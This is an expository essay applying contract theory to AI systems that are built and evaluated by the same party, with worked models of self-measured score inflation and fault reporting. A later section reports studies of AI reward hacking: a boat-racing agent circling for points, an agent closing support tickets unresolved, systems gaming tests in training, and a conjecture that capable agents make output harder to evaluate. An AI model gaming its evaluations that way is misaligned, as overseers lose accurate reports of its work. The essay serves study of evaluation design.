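# Contracts that combine building and evaluating AI systems, and the conflict of interest they create

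## Contracts in which the builder also measures the result

An organisation that buys or relies on an AI system needs someone to build it and someone to measure how well it works. A bundled contract gives both jobs to the same party, while a separated contract splits them. Under a bundled contract, the builder supplies the evidence about its own work and often earns more when that evidence looks good. Economists have studied such problems in contract theory since the 1970s, but very little of their work deals with AI, and in the two models closest to the AI case, the buyer does the measuring.

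### An invented hospital

In an invented example, a hospital pays a contractor to build a system that reads inpatients' records and warns nurses when a patient is likely to become dangerously more ill within the next day. The contractor must also test the finished system and report its accuracy as a score from 0 to 100. The fee is 500,000 dollars plus 10,000 dollars for every point of the reported score. The agreement requires a recognised measure of accuracy and leaves the details to the contractor.

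In contract theory, the hospital is the principal, the party that pays for the work or relies on it, and the contractor is the agent, the party that does the work. (This sense of "agent" is unrelated to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps.) *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) sets out the usual order of events. The principal offers a contract, and the agent accepts or refuses. The agent then takes a costly action that the principal cannot see, an outcome follows that depends partly on chance, and the principal pays the amount the contract sets for that outcome. The agent chooses the action that gives it the highest expected payment minus cost. Since the agent bears the cost of effort while the principal gets the benefit, an unobserved agent has a reason to do less than the principal would like. Economists call this moral hazard.

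*Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) describes almost the same purchase. A hospital buys a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to decide which arriving patients to admit. The provider can save money by labelling only part of the training data, buying cheap labels, or leaving faulty records in. If the classifier then gets 74% of the test cases right, the hospital cannot tell whether the provider cut corners or worked hard but drew an unlucky set of training data. Under a flat fee, the provider would profit most by choosing the cheapest option, so the hospital ties pay to the score. The amount by which pay rises with each point is the incentive strength, which is 10,000 dollars in the invented contract.

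One obstacle to setting it at a million is risk aversion. A contractor that dislikes uncertain income will want extra money if its pay depends partly on luck in the score, and a stronger incentive exposes it to more of that luck. Another obstacle is limited liability, a cap on what the contractor can lose. Without a cap, the hospital could in principle charge the contractor a huge sum in advance and then hand over the full value of whatever the system achieved. The incentives would be perfect, but hardly any contractor could afford to sign. Dütting and colleagues assume that both sides are indifferent to risk, which leaves limited liability as the only obstacle. In their basic model, money flows only from the principal to the agent.

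The hospital cares about the system's true performance on its wards next year, but the fee depends on the score that the contractor reports. *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this distinction in a model where a firm values a classifier's true accuracy but can pay only for its accuracy on a test. If the provider collects n training examples, the expected test accuracy is 1 − θ − d/nᵖ, where θ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and d and p are positive constants that describe how fast extra data helps. Each example costs the provider the same amount but improves accuracy less than the one before, so the provider stops collecting when another example would cost more than it adds to the expected fee.

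In that model the firm owns the test data, and the provider cannot see them until it has delivered the classifier. Saig and colleagues likewise give the principal control of the validation data. The provider can therefore raise its expected score only by building a better classifier. Because the hospital's contractor also runs the test, it can put some of its effort into inflating the score without improving true performance. Economists analyse such choices with multitask models, in which an agent divides its effort among tasks that the principal measures with differing accuracy.

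### How a score comes about

The contractor trains the system on some records of past patients and sets others aside for a test, because a system can do well on cases it was trained on without having learned anything general. In the strict sense, a held-out test uses data that the builder has not seen. A contractor that does its own testing can't meet this standard, because it has access to the test records even if it keeps them out of training.

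The builder then has to decide what counts as deterioration. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, a study of a commercial warning system, counted mechanical ventilation, transfer to intensive care, and death. It left out events that came after doctors had ordered comfort care only. The vendor had trained the index to detect emergency-team calls, but the study left these out because the hospitals' records did not capture them separately. The builder also has to choose how far ahead the system should predict. In the studies covered by a review, *Machine Learning–Based Early Warning Systems for Clinical Deterioration*, this ranged from 30 minutes to 30 days.

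These decisions can change the score substantially. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running a vendor's model silently on 198,494 visits to one group of hospitals in the Boston area. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The measure was AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.94 under the definition behind US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research, and 0.85 under the one that public-health authorities use for surveillance. All three definitions are respectable. If the invented contract counted an AUROC of 0.94 as 94 points, using the definition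 with the highest score instead of the one with the lowest would be worth 90,000 dollars to the contractor.

The choice of metric also affects the result. Plain accuracy, the share of correct answers, would be nearly worthless because only 2.9% of the visits involved sepsis under the research definition, so a program that never raised an alarm would be right 97% of the time. On a different measure, which reflects how many of the alarms are real, the research definition scored highest instead of the quality-reporting one, partly because sepsis is more common under the research definition.

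The choice of patients also affects the result. Under the research definition, Dutta and colleagues got 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients whom the emergency department admitted to hospital. The larger group includes many people the department sent home, very few of whom had sepsis. The figure also fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, which doctors commonly order when they already suspect sepsis. A hospital that wants early warning would probably care most about that last figure, but vendors don't have to present it first.

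Evaluating a system built on a large language model, a program that responds to written instructions, involves further choices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, lists the main ones in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026): which test items to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model, and how to score its answers. Evaluators may also adjust the prompts over several rounds to bring out what a model can do. They underestimate the model if they adjust too little, but too much adjustment tunes the prompts to the test. Under the guidance, they should record what they changed in each round, why, and how the result changed.

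The harness or scaffold, the software that feeds a model its task, gives it tools and decides when it stops, can also affect the result. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the programming tasks in a benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, under a standardised harness, and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, and the harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in which runs succeeded. The harness matters more than that figure suggests, because the choice of model explained only 2.7%, and one of the three models still lost 5.8 to 7.5 points in one harness. The effect probably depends on the benchmark, as *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) concludes. Its measure of how similar model rankings are under different harnesses ranged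 from 0.151 on one benchmark to 0.852 on another.

### Who measures for whom

The hospital case is an example of a vendor validating what it sells. The buyer is the principal, and there is a written contract. The vendor usually has an incentive to report good results even without a fee formula as blunt as the invented one, because a good validation figure helps to win the sale. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found that 70 to 80% of US hospitals reported predictive models from the vendor of their records system. Among hospitals that used such models, 62.6% in 2023 and 70.7% in 2024 had checked the accuracy of all or most of them. The share that did not know who had developed their models rose from 1.0% to 16.8%. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that an outside check of a widely sold sepsis model found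 an AUROC of 0.63, far below the advertised figure.

A company that develops a general-purpose model and evaluates it before release is in a different position. Its principals are the customers, investors and members of the public who will rely on what it reports. Customers and investors sign agreements with the company, but these do not normally set a price for a benchmark score, and the public has no agreement with it at all. A good score rewards the company indirectly, through sales, investment and the freedom to release the model. Law can fill part of the gap. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of certain general-purpose models to evaluate them by standardised protocols but offers little guidance on what those protocols should contain. The developer therefore makes most of the choices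 that the hospital's contractor makes.

Developers also hire outside evaluators, usually under a written contract. This is a separated contract, because different parties build and measure. But the public, the principal that most needs an accurate score, is not a party to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls these hired evaluators second-party contractors and keeps the term "third party" for evaluators without commercial or contractual entanglement with the developer. Developers also decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, so even an evaluator with its own funding may need the developer's goodwill.

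### Honest error, too little testing and score inflation

If the contractor reports a score of 85 and the hospital later finds 78 on its own wards, the contractor may have made an honest mistake. *Augur* (2026), which describes a tool for rehearsing reactions to product and policy changes, reports that one language model scored 0% with a generic prompt and 73% with the prompt the tool uses. With the generic prompt, the model gave answers outside the five that the test allowed. A tester with no stake in the result could have reported the 0% in good faith, and a larger test with the same prompt would have given about the same score.

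Chance is another explanation. Suppose the score is the percentage of test patients whom the system classifies correctly, and its true accuracy is 80%. On a test of 200 patients, the standard deviation of the score is about 2.8 points, so roughly one test in twenty will give a score more than 5.5 points above or below the true accuracy. With 2,000 patients, that margin shrinks to about 1.8 points, but buyers often cannot afford the larger test. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues observe that a firm with a very large test set would do better to train its own model on it.

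They also show that chance error in the test doesn't affect the decisions of a provider that maximises its average profit, because such a provider responds to the average score. If the best achievable accuracy is known, a payment proportional to the score then secures the buyer at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what it could get with perfect information, even if the test consists of one case. But the proof assumes that the score is right on average, and a provider that runs its own test can bias the score.

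The contractor can inflate the score without falsifying any records. If it draws five separate samples of 200 patients, tests the system on each and reports the best result, the reported score will on average be about 3.3 points too high, which adds 33,000 dollars to the fee without improving the system. It could also train the system on patients who will appear in the test, or try several definitions of deterioration and report the one that gives the highest score. This last method may be hard to distinguish from ordinary judgement, because a contractor that properly chose the same definition in advance, for a clinical reason, could submit an identical report.

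The missing seven points therefore do not show what the contractor did. Chance errors make some scores too high and others too low, so it would be suspicious if the scores were too high in every one of a long run of contracts, but a hospital with one contract has only one gap to judge from.

The conflict of interest exists from the day the hospital signs, before the contractor has tested anything, and it remains even if the contractor measures scrupulously. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes AI companies' evaluations of their own models as often sophisticated and commendably transparent, but limited because the companies are evaluating themselves. It concludes that they cannot credibly evaluate their own products, any more than a firm can audit its own accounts. This claim is about what outsiders have reason to believe, and a self-measured score may still be correct. *A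 Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) takes a milder position, calling the conflict "potential" and accepting self-evaluation, but having independent evaluators re-run 2% of the submissions.

An honest contractor also has reason to want such a check. Without one, it cannot prove that the 85 it reports is accurate, and a cautious hospital will discount its report along with every other contractor's.

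## How pay tied to a self-measured score divides the builder's effort

Discounting the contractor's report may correct the hospital's estimate, but it doesn't change how the contractor spends its time, because the fee still rises with every reported point. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard multitask model. Its main examples are employees and tradesmen who do not measure their own work, so the model must be extended to cover the hospital's contractor, which does.

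### Pay for one task when another goes unmeasured

In a dispute over paying schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores, supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and to drill the narrow skills tested in the exams.

In the model, a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking. These efforts cost the teacher C and bring the school a benefit B, both of which depend on t₁ and t₂. The school sees only a noisy test result, x = t₁ + ε, where the noise ε has variance σ². It pays s + βx, where s is a fixed sum and β is the incentive strength. A teacher with risk aversion r values this contract at the expected pay, minus C, minus a risk premium of ½rβ²σ². The school doesn't mind risk, so the two sides together gain B − C − ½rβ²σ². The fixed sum drops out because it only moves money between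 them. The best contract maximises this joint gain, given that the teacher will choose t₁ and t₂ to suit their own interests.

Restricting pay to a straight line is less arbitrary than it looks. Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown in earlier work that linear pay is best when the agent works continuously and can watch its results build up. They think it suits periods of a month or a year better than longer ones.

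If the teacher would do some of both kinds of teaching anyway, the best incentive strength is

β = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and C₁₂ measures how much work on one task makes further work on the other more tiring. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, so each extra unit of exam drill displaces C₁₂/C₂₂ units of higher-order teaching. The numerator is therefore the benefit of the drill minus the value of the teaching it displaces. The denominator reduces β further to allow for risk.

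Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal 1, and let rσ² be 0.5. If teaching one skill makes the other neither easier nor harder to teach, C₁₂ is 0 and β is 0.67. If C₁₂ is 0.5, β falls to 0.36, although the test is just as accurate. If C₁₂ is −0.5, so that teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, β rises to 1.09. The right reward for a measured task depends heavily on a task that the school can't measure. Since the school can't pay for higher-order teaching, it can encourage such teaching only by paying less for the work that competes with it.

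### When a flat fee is best

Sometimes it is best to offer no incentive at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why home-remodelling contracts so rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and very disruptive. Suppose the contractor divides its hours between speed, which the owner can measure, and care, which the owner can't. The contractor finds an hour spent on one no harder than an hour spent on the other, and a job done without any care is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so the contractor will work a certain number of hours without a bonus.

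Under a flat fee, the contractor has no reason to prefer one split of its hours between care and speed over another, so it will follow the owner's wishes. Any bonus for speed gives it a reason to move every hour from care to speed. The flat fee is therefore best even if the contractor is indifferent to risk and the owner can measure speed perfectly.

The hospital's contractor also has duties of this kind. It could spend a week fitting the alarms to the nurses' routine or gaining another point on the test. If the system is useless unless the alarms fit that routine, the 1991 argument favours a flat fee. But the provider in Saig and colleagues' model would cut corners under a flat fee. The results differ because the contractor in the 1991 model does some work willingly, whereas the classifier provider does only what pays. A firm that takes pride in its work or hopes for the hospital's next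 contract is probably closer to the 1991 assumption, but the hospital has to judge this for itself.

A principal can also encourage unmeasured work by forbidding activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that such restrictions should be tighter where performance is harder to measure, which may be why poorly measured jobs have many rules. For example, the hospital might bar its contractor from changing the definition of deterioration after seeing the results.

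### Dividing tasks between two agents

Holmstrom and Milgrom then consider a principal who divides many small tasks between two identical agents. In their model, the principal should never make both agents responsible for the same task, because each would then need a risk premium for the same noise. The principal should give the easily measured tasks to one agent and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other. The first agent gets strong incentives and works harder, while the second gets weak incentives and a lighter load. Neither can then earn more by neglecting a hard-to-measure task for an easily measured one.

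This argument only loosely supports separating building from evaluation. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that in their model, who does which task has no effect on what the principal knows. In an AI contract it can have a large effect, because a score from the builder is less trustworthy than the same score from someone else. They also assume that the principal can divide the work freely, that measurement errors are independent, and that effort on any task is an equal substitute for effort on any other. They acknowledge that the model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed" and that some pairs of tasks, such as producing quickly and producing well, may be impossible to split.

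### A builder that can inflate its own score

Teachers can also raise scores without teaching anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. They observe in a footnote that such manipulation could replace random noise in their model. The party paying would then set incentives to balance the waste from manipulation against the gain in real work.

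An invented model applies that idea to a builder that measures its own system. Let b be the system's true performance, in units worth 1 each to the principal, and m the amount by which the builder inflates the score. The builder reports a score R = b + m + noise, and the principal pays a fixed fee s plus βR. Building costs the builder b²/2 and inflating costs it m²/(2k), where k is the ease of inflation. As k approaches zero, the cost of any given amount of inflation grows without limit.

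The builder chooses b and m to maximise its expected pay minus its costs and risk premium:

s + β(b + m) − b²/2 − m²/(2k) − ½rσ²β².

Another unit of true performance adds β to the expected pay and b to the cost, so the builder stops at b = β. Another unit of inflation also adds β to the pay but costs m/k, so the builder stops at m = kβ. The principal values only b. Substituting the builder's choices, the joint surplus is

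b − b²/2 − m²/(2k) − ½rσ²β² = β − ½(1 + k + rσ²)β².

The surplus is greatest when β = 1/(1 + k + rσ²), where it equals β/2. The table uses rσ² = 0.5. Its middle column shows the case where the principal overlooks the possibility of score inflation and leaves the pay formula unchanged.

| | No inflation possible (k = 0) | Inflation possible (k = 1), pay unchanged | Inflation possible (k = 1), pay adjusted |
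|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive strength β | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| True performance | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Expected score | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| Surplus | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.200 |

In the hospital example, if a point of true accuracy were worth 25,000 dollars, the agreed payment of 10,000 dollars a point would correspond to a β of 0.4.

The principal in the last column knows that a score of 0.8 means a true performance of 0.4, and it has chosen the best contract available, but it still ends up 0.133 worse off than if inflation were impossible. Of this, 0.08 is what the builder spends on inflation, which the principal has to cover through the fixed sum. The other 0.053 is the net loss from tying pay less strongly to the score, which results in a worse system. Removing the incentive entirely would stop the inflation, but true performance would also fall to zero, because this builder only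 makes an effort when doing so raises its pay.

If builders compete for the contract until they only break even, the principal bears the whole loss. The builder would be willing to promise not to inflate the score in return for stronger incentives and a share of the gain, but the principal cannot check whether the builder keeps that promise.

An evaluator who removes all inflation is therefore worth hiring for any fee below 0.133. A partial remedy brings a less than proportionate benefit, since reducing k from 1 to 0.5 adds 0.05 to the surplus and reducing it from 0.5 to 0 adds another 0.083. The evaluator must also measure about as precisely as the builder did. If it removes the inflation but raises rσ² from 0.5 to 1.5, perhaps because it can afford only a small test, the whole gain disappears, because the formula treats k and rσ² identically, in line with Holmstrom and Milgrom's footnote.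 These figures assume that the evaluator has no reason to favour anyone.

### How far the numbers depend on the assumptions

In this model, inflating the score doesn't make building any harder. In a real firm the same engineers might do both, which would make the two activities substitutes. Adding ½bm to the builder's costs represents this. With k = 1, the best β then falls to 0.36, true performance to 0.24 and the surplus to 0.12, so an evaluator who removed all inflation would be worth about 0.21.

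The cost of a small lie matters more. Under the formula m²/(2k), the first bit of inflation costs almost nothing, so the builder always inflates a little when pay depends on the score. *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts* (2021) finds something similar in a different model, where the best contract always leaves some manipulation in place if small lies cost little and hard work is valuable. If even small lies cost a lot, a contract can reward hard work without inviting manipulation. If inflation in the invented model cost the builder an extra 0.5 per unit from the start, perhaps through the risk of exposure, a β of 0.5 would produce no inflation and a surplus of 0.31, close to the 0.333 available when inflation is impossible.

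An AI developer that tests its own system can probably tell small lies about the results with little effort. It can run a few more samples and report the best, and hardly anyone outside could notice.

The principal also has to know k. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2021) studies a decision-maker who doesn't know how good each agent is at gaming. Boosting the data has the same kind of quadratic cost as inflation in the invented model, but none of the agents' effort is productive. The decision-maker can't tell a strong agent from a skilled manipulator, and the more weight it puts on the data, the more the manipulators distort them. It does best by committing in advance to respond less than the data seem to justify. In the paper's illustration, a rule with a slope of 0.7 exactly fits the data that agents produce in response to it, but a slope of 0.6 leads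 to more accurate decisions.

A single large buyer could perhaps hold to such a rule. Frankel and Kartik note that in a competitive market, a bank that deliberately underused credit data would be at a disadvantage. The customers of a general-purpose AI model seem to be in the same position. Each does best to weigh a benchmark score by how informative it currently is, but together they may reward high scores more than is good for them.

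All of these models assume that the parties know what effort can achieve. Contracts between parties who don't know this need a different theory. The invented model also treats testing only as a source of scores, although tests help builders find faults.

### The same theory applied to AI systems

Several researchers have also applied multitask theory with the AI system itself as the agent and the people who train it as the principal. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a contract to a reward function, the rule that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. Neither can cover every situation. For example, when OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

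Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers often mistake several tasks for one. A robot sent for coffee also has to avoid hurting people in the break room. Designers can reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but they will find it hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers may need to reward speed less than they could, or leave a measurable outcome out of the reward.

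Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also borrow an example from earlier economic work that resembles a bundled contract. A repair shop that pays its mechanics for completed repairs gives them a reason to tell customers that sound cars need fixing. The shop can count the repairs but can't easily check the diagnoses. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes their paper as mostly a conceptual framework, which seems fair because they apply lessons from economics without building a new model.

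*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models reward hacking, its term for behaviour that scores well without doing what the principal wanted. In the model, an AI agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its output, such as accuracy and brevity, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the evaluation drives the agent in place of the principal's real aims. The agent acts as if it gave each unmeasured quality a weight of (1 − λ) times its true worth. A measured quality gets the same weight plus λ times the weight that the evaluation gives it.

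Wang and Huang's main result is that the agent puts too little effort into every unmeasured quality and leaves the principal worse off. Because total effort is fixed, the extra weight on measured qualities draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. The proof holds if both the ideal plan and the agent's plan give every quality some effort. The assumption that λ is above zero already contains most of the conclusion, because it means that the agent cares relatively less about whatever the evaluation misses. Wang and Huang call reward hacking a "structural equilibrium" under any training method, but they prove only that an agent with this bias will act on it.

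They also define a distortion index for each quality, which developers could calculate before release. The index is λ times the ratio of the quality's evaluation weight to its true worth, plus (1 − λ). The agent does not always overinvest in a measured quality whose index is above 1, although Wang and Huang state that it does. For example, three qualities could each be worth 1 and have evaluation weights of 1.1, 10 and 0. If λ is 0.5 and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the first quality has an index of 1.05 but gets only 3.5% of the effort instead of the ideal third, because the second gets almost all of it. The index still correctly ranks qualities of equal worth by how much effort they get.

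Another of the paper's results concerns AI agents that use tools such as browsers and databases. Each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and 100 tools make 4,950. Under the paper's assumptions, if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero.

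Wang and Huang also claim that distortion must eventually exceed that of any system with a fixed share of unmeasured qualities. This requires distortion to rise as coverage falls, which the main result they cite doesn't establish. Distortion can also fall with coverage. Suppose, as before, that λ is 0.5, the square-root rule applies, and every quality is worth 1, and that the evaluation gives a weight of 1 to a single quality. With two qualities, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the measured one, and the principal loses about 5% of the possible value. With a hundred qualities, the agent spends 3.9% on the measured one instead of the ideal 1%, and the loss is about 0.5%. An evaluation that measures almost nothing distorts effort very little, much as a flat fee does. The claim could hold if the few measured qualities carried increasing weight as the number of tools grew, but Wang and Huang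 don't assume this.

They give only an intuition for their further claim that better evaluation and better training reinforce each other. They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will use resources to make its output harder to evaluate, which would be the AI system's version of score inflation, but they say they haven't proved this.

### How an AI system differs from a company as agent

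A company wants money, spends its own resources on the work, and has assets that a court can seize. An AI system may differ in all three ways. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that AI agents need not dislike work, so their designers may be able to prevent shirking without monitoring. But nobody can be sure what a trained system is optimising, and AI agents currently have no legal identity, so a contract cannot hold them responsible. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that incentive pay relies on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and that agents often fail because they lack competence rather than motivation.

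*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) takes the opposite view and assumes that AI agents maximise what their users pay them minus their own costs. The paper notes that this partly conflates the agents with the companies that provide them. The assumption is reasonable for the provider, which sets the prices and collects the money. It is harder to defend for the AI system, though the system may pick up its provider's goals in training.

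In the invented model, the rσ² term probably disappears when the agent is an AI system in training, because the system has no income to protect from bad luck, but the k term remains. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent told to resolve support tickets quickly that closes them unresolved. A designer can respond as the hospital would, by putting less weight on the score, and has the advantage of writing the reward function.

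The firm that later uses the system may not have that option. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an AI agent that values both its owner's profit and a proxy score, which it might raise by passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent diverts computing capacity to the proxy until the gain in score no longer exceeds the loss in expected profit. The owner foresees this but can't change the agent's reward rule, so it can only give the agent less capacity or, in an extended version of the model, pay for verification. When every firm verifies more, however, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, so the agents have less reason to do it, which can offset part of the benefit of verification.

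A developer that tests its own model is an agent towards its customers and a principal towards its AI system. If the system learns to game a test during training, the company's reported score goes up even if nobody there intended it. The company could put less weight on that test in training, but this might lower the score that helps to sell the product. It has less reason to make this change when customers reward the score more strongly.

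## Why builders have weak reasons to find their own faults

If the hospital's contractor tests its warning system carefully, it may find faults while there is still time to fix them, such as a failure to detect deterioration in dialysis patients. The hospital wants the contractor to search hard for such faults, but finding one puts the contractor's fee at risk. The contractor can protect its fee without inflating any score by searching less thoroughly.

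### Tasks that work against each other

Economists call two tasks conflicting if effort on one lowers the chance of success at the other. Working at one does not make the other more tiring, as it could in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The standard treatment is in Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont's textbook *Contract Theory* (2005). Schmitz (2012), in *Job Design with Conflicting Tasks Reconsidered*, summarizes the textbook's conclusion that it is very difficult to get one agent to work at both tasks, so the principal does better to hire two.

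The agents in this theory don't mind risk but can't pay fines, so the principal has to offer a bonus for success. An idle agent sometimes succeeds by luck and collects the bonus. To make working more attractive than idling, the bonus must on average be worth more than the effort, and economists call the excess a rent. If one agent has both tasks and they conflict, working at both only slightly raises the chance of succeeding at both, so the rent has to be large.

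*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) applied the idea to people who gather information, such as lawyers. In the model, as *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates it, a decision-maker can choose A, choose B or keep the status quo. Evidence for only one option favours that option, and evidence for both cancels out. The decision-maker can see the evidence, but no court could verify it, so the investigator's pay has to depend on the decision instead. An investigator who finds evidence on both sides is therefore paid the same as one who finds nothing, because the decision-maker keeps the status quo in both cases.

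Suppose, for illustration, that each search costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.25. If the decision-maker uses two investigators, one searching for A and one for B, and rewards each only when the decision goes its way, each earns a reward with probability 0.25 × 0.75. A reward of 5.33 then just covers the cost of searching, and the decision-maker pays 2 in total on average. A lone investigator who has searched for A gains less from searching for B, because evidence for B might cancel evidence it has already found for A. It will do both searches only if a decision for either side earns it at least 8, so the decision-maker pays 3 on average. If searches succeed half the time or more, no reward is large enough, because a second find is at least as likely to lose the investigator a reward as to earn it one.

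Employing two advocates can also require paying them rents. Beniers and colleagues show that if evidence arrives over two periods, an advocate whose opponent has already found something can no longer win the decision outright. To keep that advocate searching, the decision-maker has to reward it when the status quo is kept, but an advocate can also get that reward by doing nothing. Having the advocates search in turn avoids this problem, because the second one's reward can depend on what the first one found. However, it takes longer or leaves each side less time to search.

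If a court could verify what an investigator found, the decision-maker could pay for each find directly, and one investigator would do as well as two. Software faults are often easy to verify, because someone else can run the system on the same records and see it fail. But a builder who is also paid for the finished system still has a conflict of interest.

### The price of a builder's own fault report

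In a hypothetical contract, the builder earns 10 if nobody reports a fault and nothing if somebody does. The system has a serious fault with probability 0.3. A proper test costs 0.6 and finds an existing fault with probability 0.8, so it finds a fault 24% of the time. The principal can verify a reported fault but can't see how hard anyone looked.

A separate tester loses nothing by finding a fault, so it will run the test if the reward per verified fault is at least c/(qd), where c is the cost of the test, q is the probability that the system has a fault, and d is the probability that the test finds it. A builder that reports a fault also loses B, its fee for a system with no reported fault, so it needs a reward of at least B + c/(qd). If B = 10, c = 0.6 and qd = 0.24, the separate tester needs 2.5 per verified fault and the builder needs 12.5.

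The incentive to build faulty systems is a bigger problem than the expense. The builder now gets 12.5 for a system with a fault and 10 for a sound one, so it could plant a fault, report it without running any test and earn 2.5 more. Even a builder too honest to do that has less reason to be careful. If careless work raises the probability of a fault from 0.3 to 0.6, the builder's expected earnings, after paying for the test, rise from 10 to 10.6. A higher fee for sound systems would not help, because the reward for reporting a fault would have to rise by the same amount. The separate tester does not create this problem, because although it also earns more when systems are bad, it doesn't build them.

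The principal might instead pay the 0.6 directly and check that the builder ran a test. But the payment wouldn't make the builder try hard to find faults. The builder would still prefer to find none, and it would still choose which patients to include and which odd results to follow up. The written record of a test that catches one fault in ten may look much like the record of one that catches eight in ten.

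### Testing after building

Bolton and Dewatripont's agents work on both tasks at once, whereas a builder usually finishes a version before testing it. Schmitz shows that doing the tasks in sequence can reverse the conclusion. In his model, success at the first task makes effort at the second less effective, so the agent needs a bigger bonus to make that effort and earns a larger rent in the second stage. An agent who has both tasks works harder at the first to get that rent, an incentive that an agent hired only for the first task lacks.

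Suppose effort costs an agent 1 in each stage, and an agent who makes no effort succeeds 20% of the time. Effort raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points in the first stage. In the second stage, it raises it by 50 points after a failure but only 25 after a success. By Schmitz's formulas, the principal then pays an average of 2.8 to a single agent, or 3.08 in total to two agents.

This looks much like software, because a better system leaves a tester less to find. But in Schmitz's model, pay can depend on whether the first task succeeded, regardless of the second, and success in the second never reduces the agent's pay. The hospital runs the test because it doesn't yet know whether the system was built successfully, and a builder that finds a fault loses its fee. Schmitz's result fits better where both outcomes are easy to observe, as when one firm builds a road or a bridge and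 then operates it. Combining tasks can also save work. In *Les coûts des expertises judiciaires dans les procédures inquisitoire et accusatoire*, Oytana finds that the inquisitorial procedure has the lower expected cost of expertise when economies of scale are large.

### Faults that cost the builder later

A builder could reply that it has a strong reason to find faults early, because they will cost it more after delivery. So far, a hidden fault in the invented contract has cost the builder nothing. If instead the fault surfaces with probability 0.5 and then costs the builder 20 in compensation and lost business, staying silent about a faulty system is worth 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0. The reward the builder needs for reporting a fault then falls from 12.5 to 2.5, the same as the separate tester's.

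The table shows what the builder expects to earn, before the cost of building, under each arrangement.

| | Careful work (fault probability 0.3) | Careless work (fault probability 0.6) | Gain from care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tests | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Builder tests for 12.5 per fault | 10 | 10.6 | −0.6 |
| Separate tester | 7.6 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Builder tests for 2.5 per fault and pays for hidden faults | 7.0 | 4.6 | 2.4 |

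In this example, the reward the builder needs to test and report is 12.5 minus the expected later cost of a hidden fault. If that cost is below 2.5, the builder earns more from a reported fault than from a sound system. If the builder loses 20 when a hidden fault surfaces, the chance of it surfacing must be more than one in eight for a sound system to pay better. Once the expected cost reaches 12.5, the builder will test and report without any reward.

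The builder can also repair a fault quietly and keep the fee. If the repair costs 2, each fault found saves the builder 8 on average, and a 24% chance of saving 8 justifies a test costing 0.6. The builder will then test without any reward, and the principal gets a better system but never learns what was wrong with it. Late in a project, a repair may mean retraining the system and missing the delivery date. If that costs 9, each fault found saves only 1, and the test costs more than it saves on average. This is probably why the conflict matters less in day-to-day debugging than in the last checks before release.

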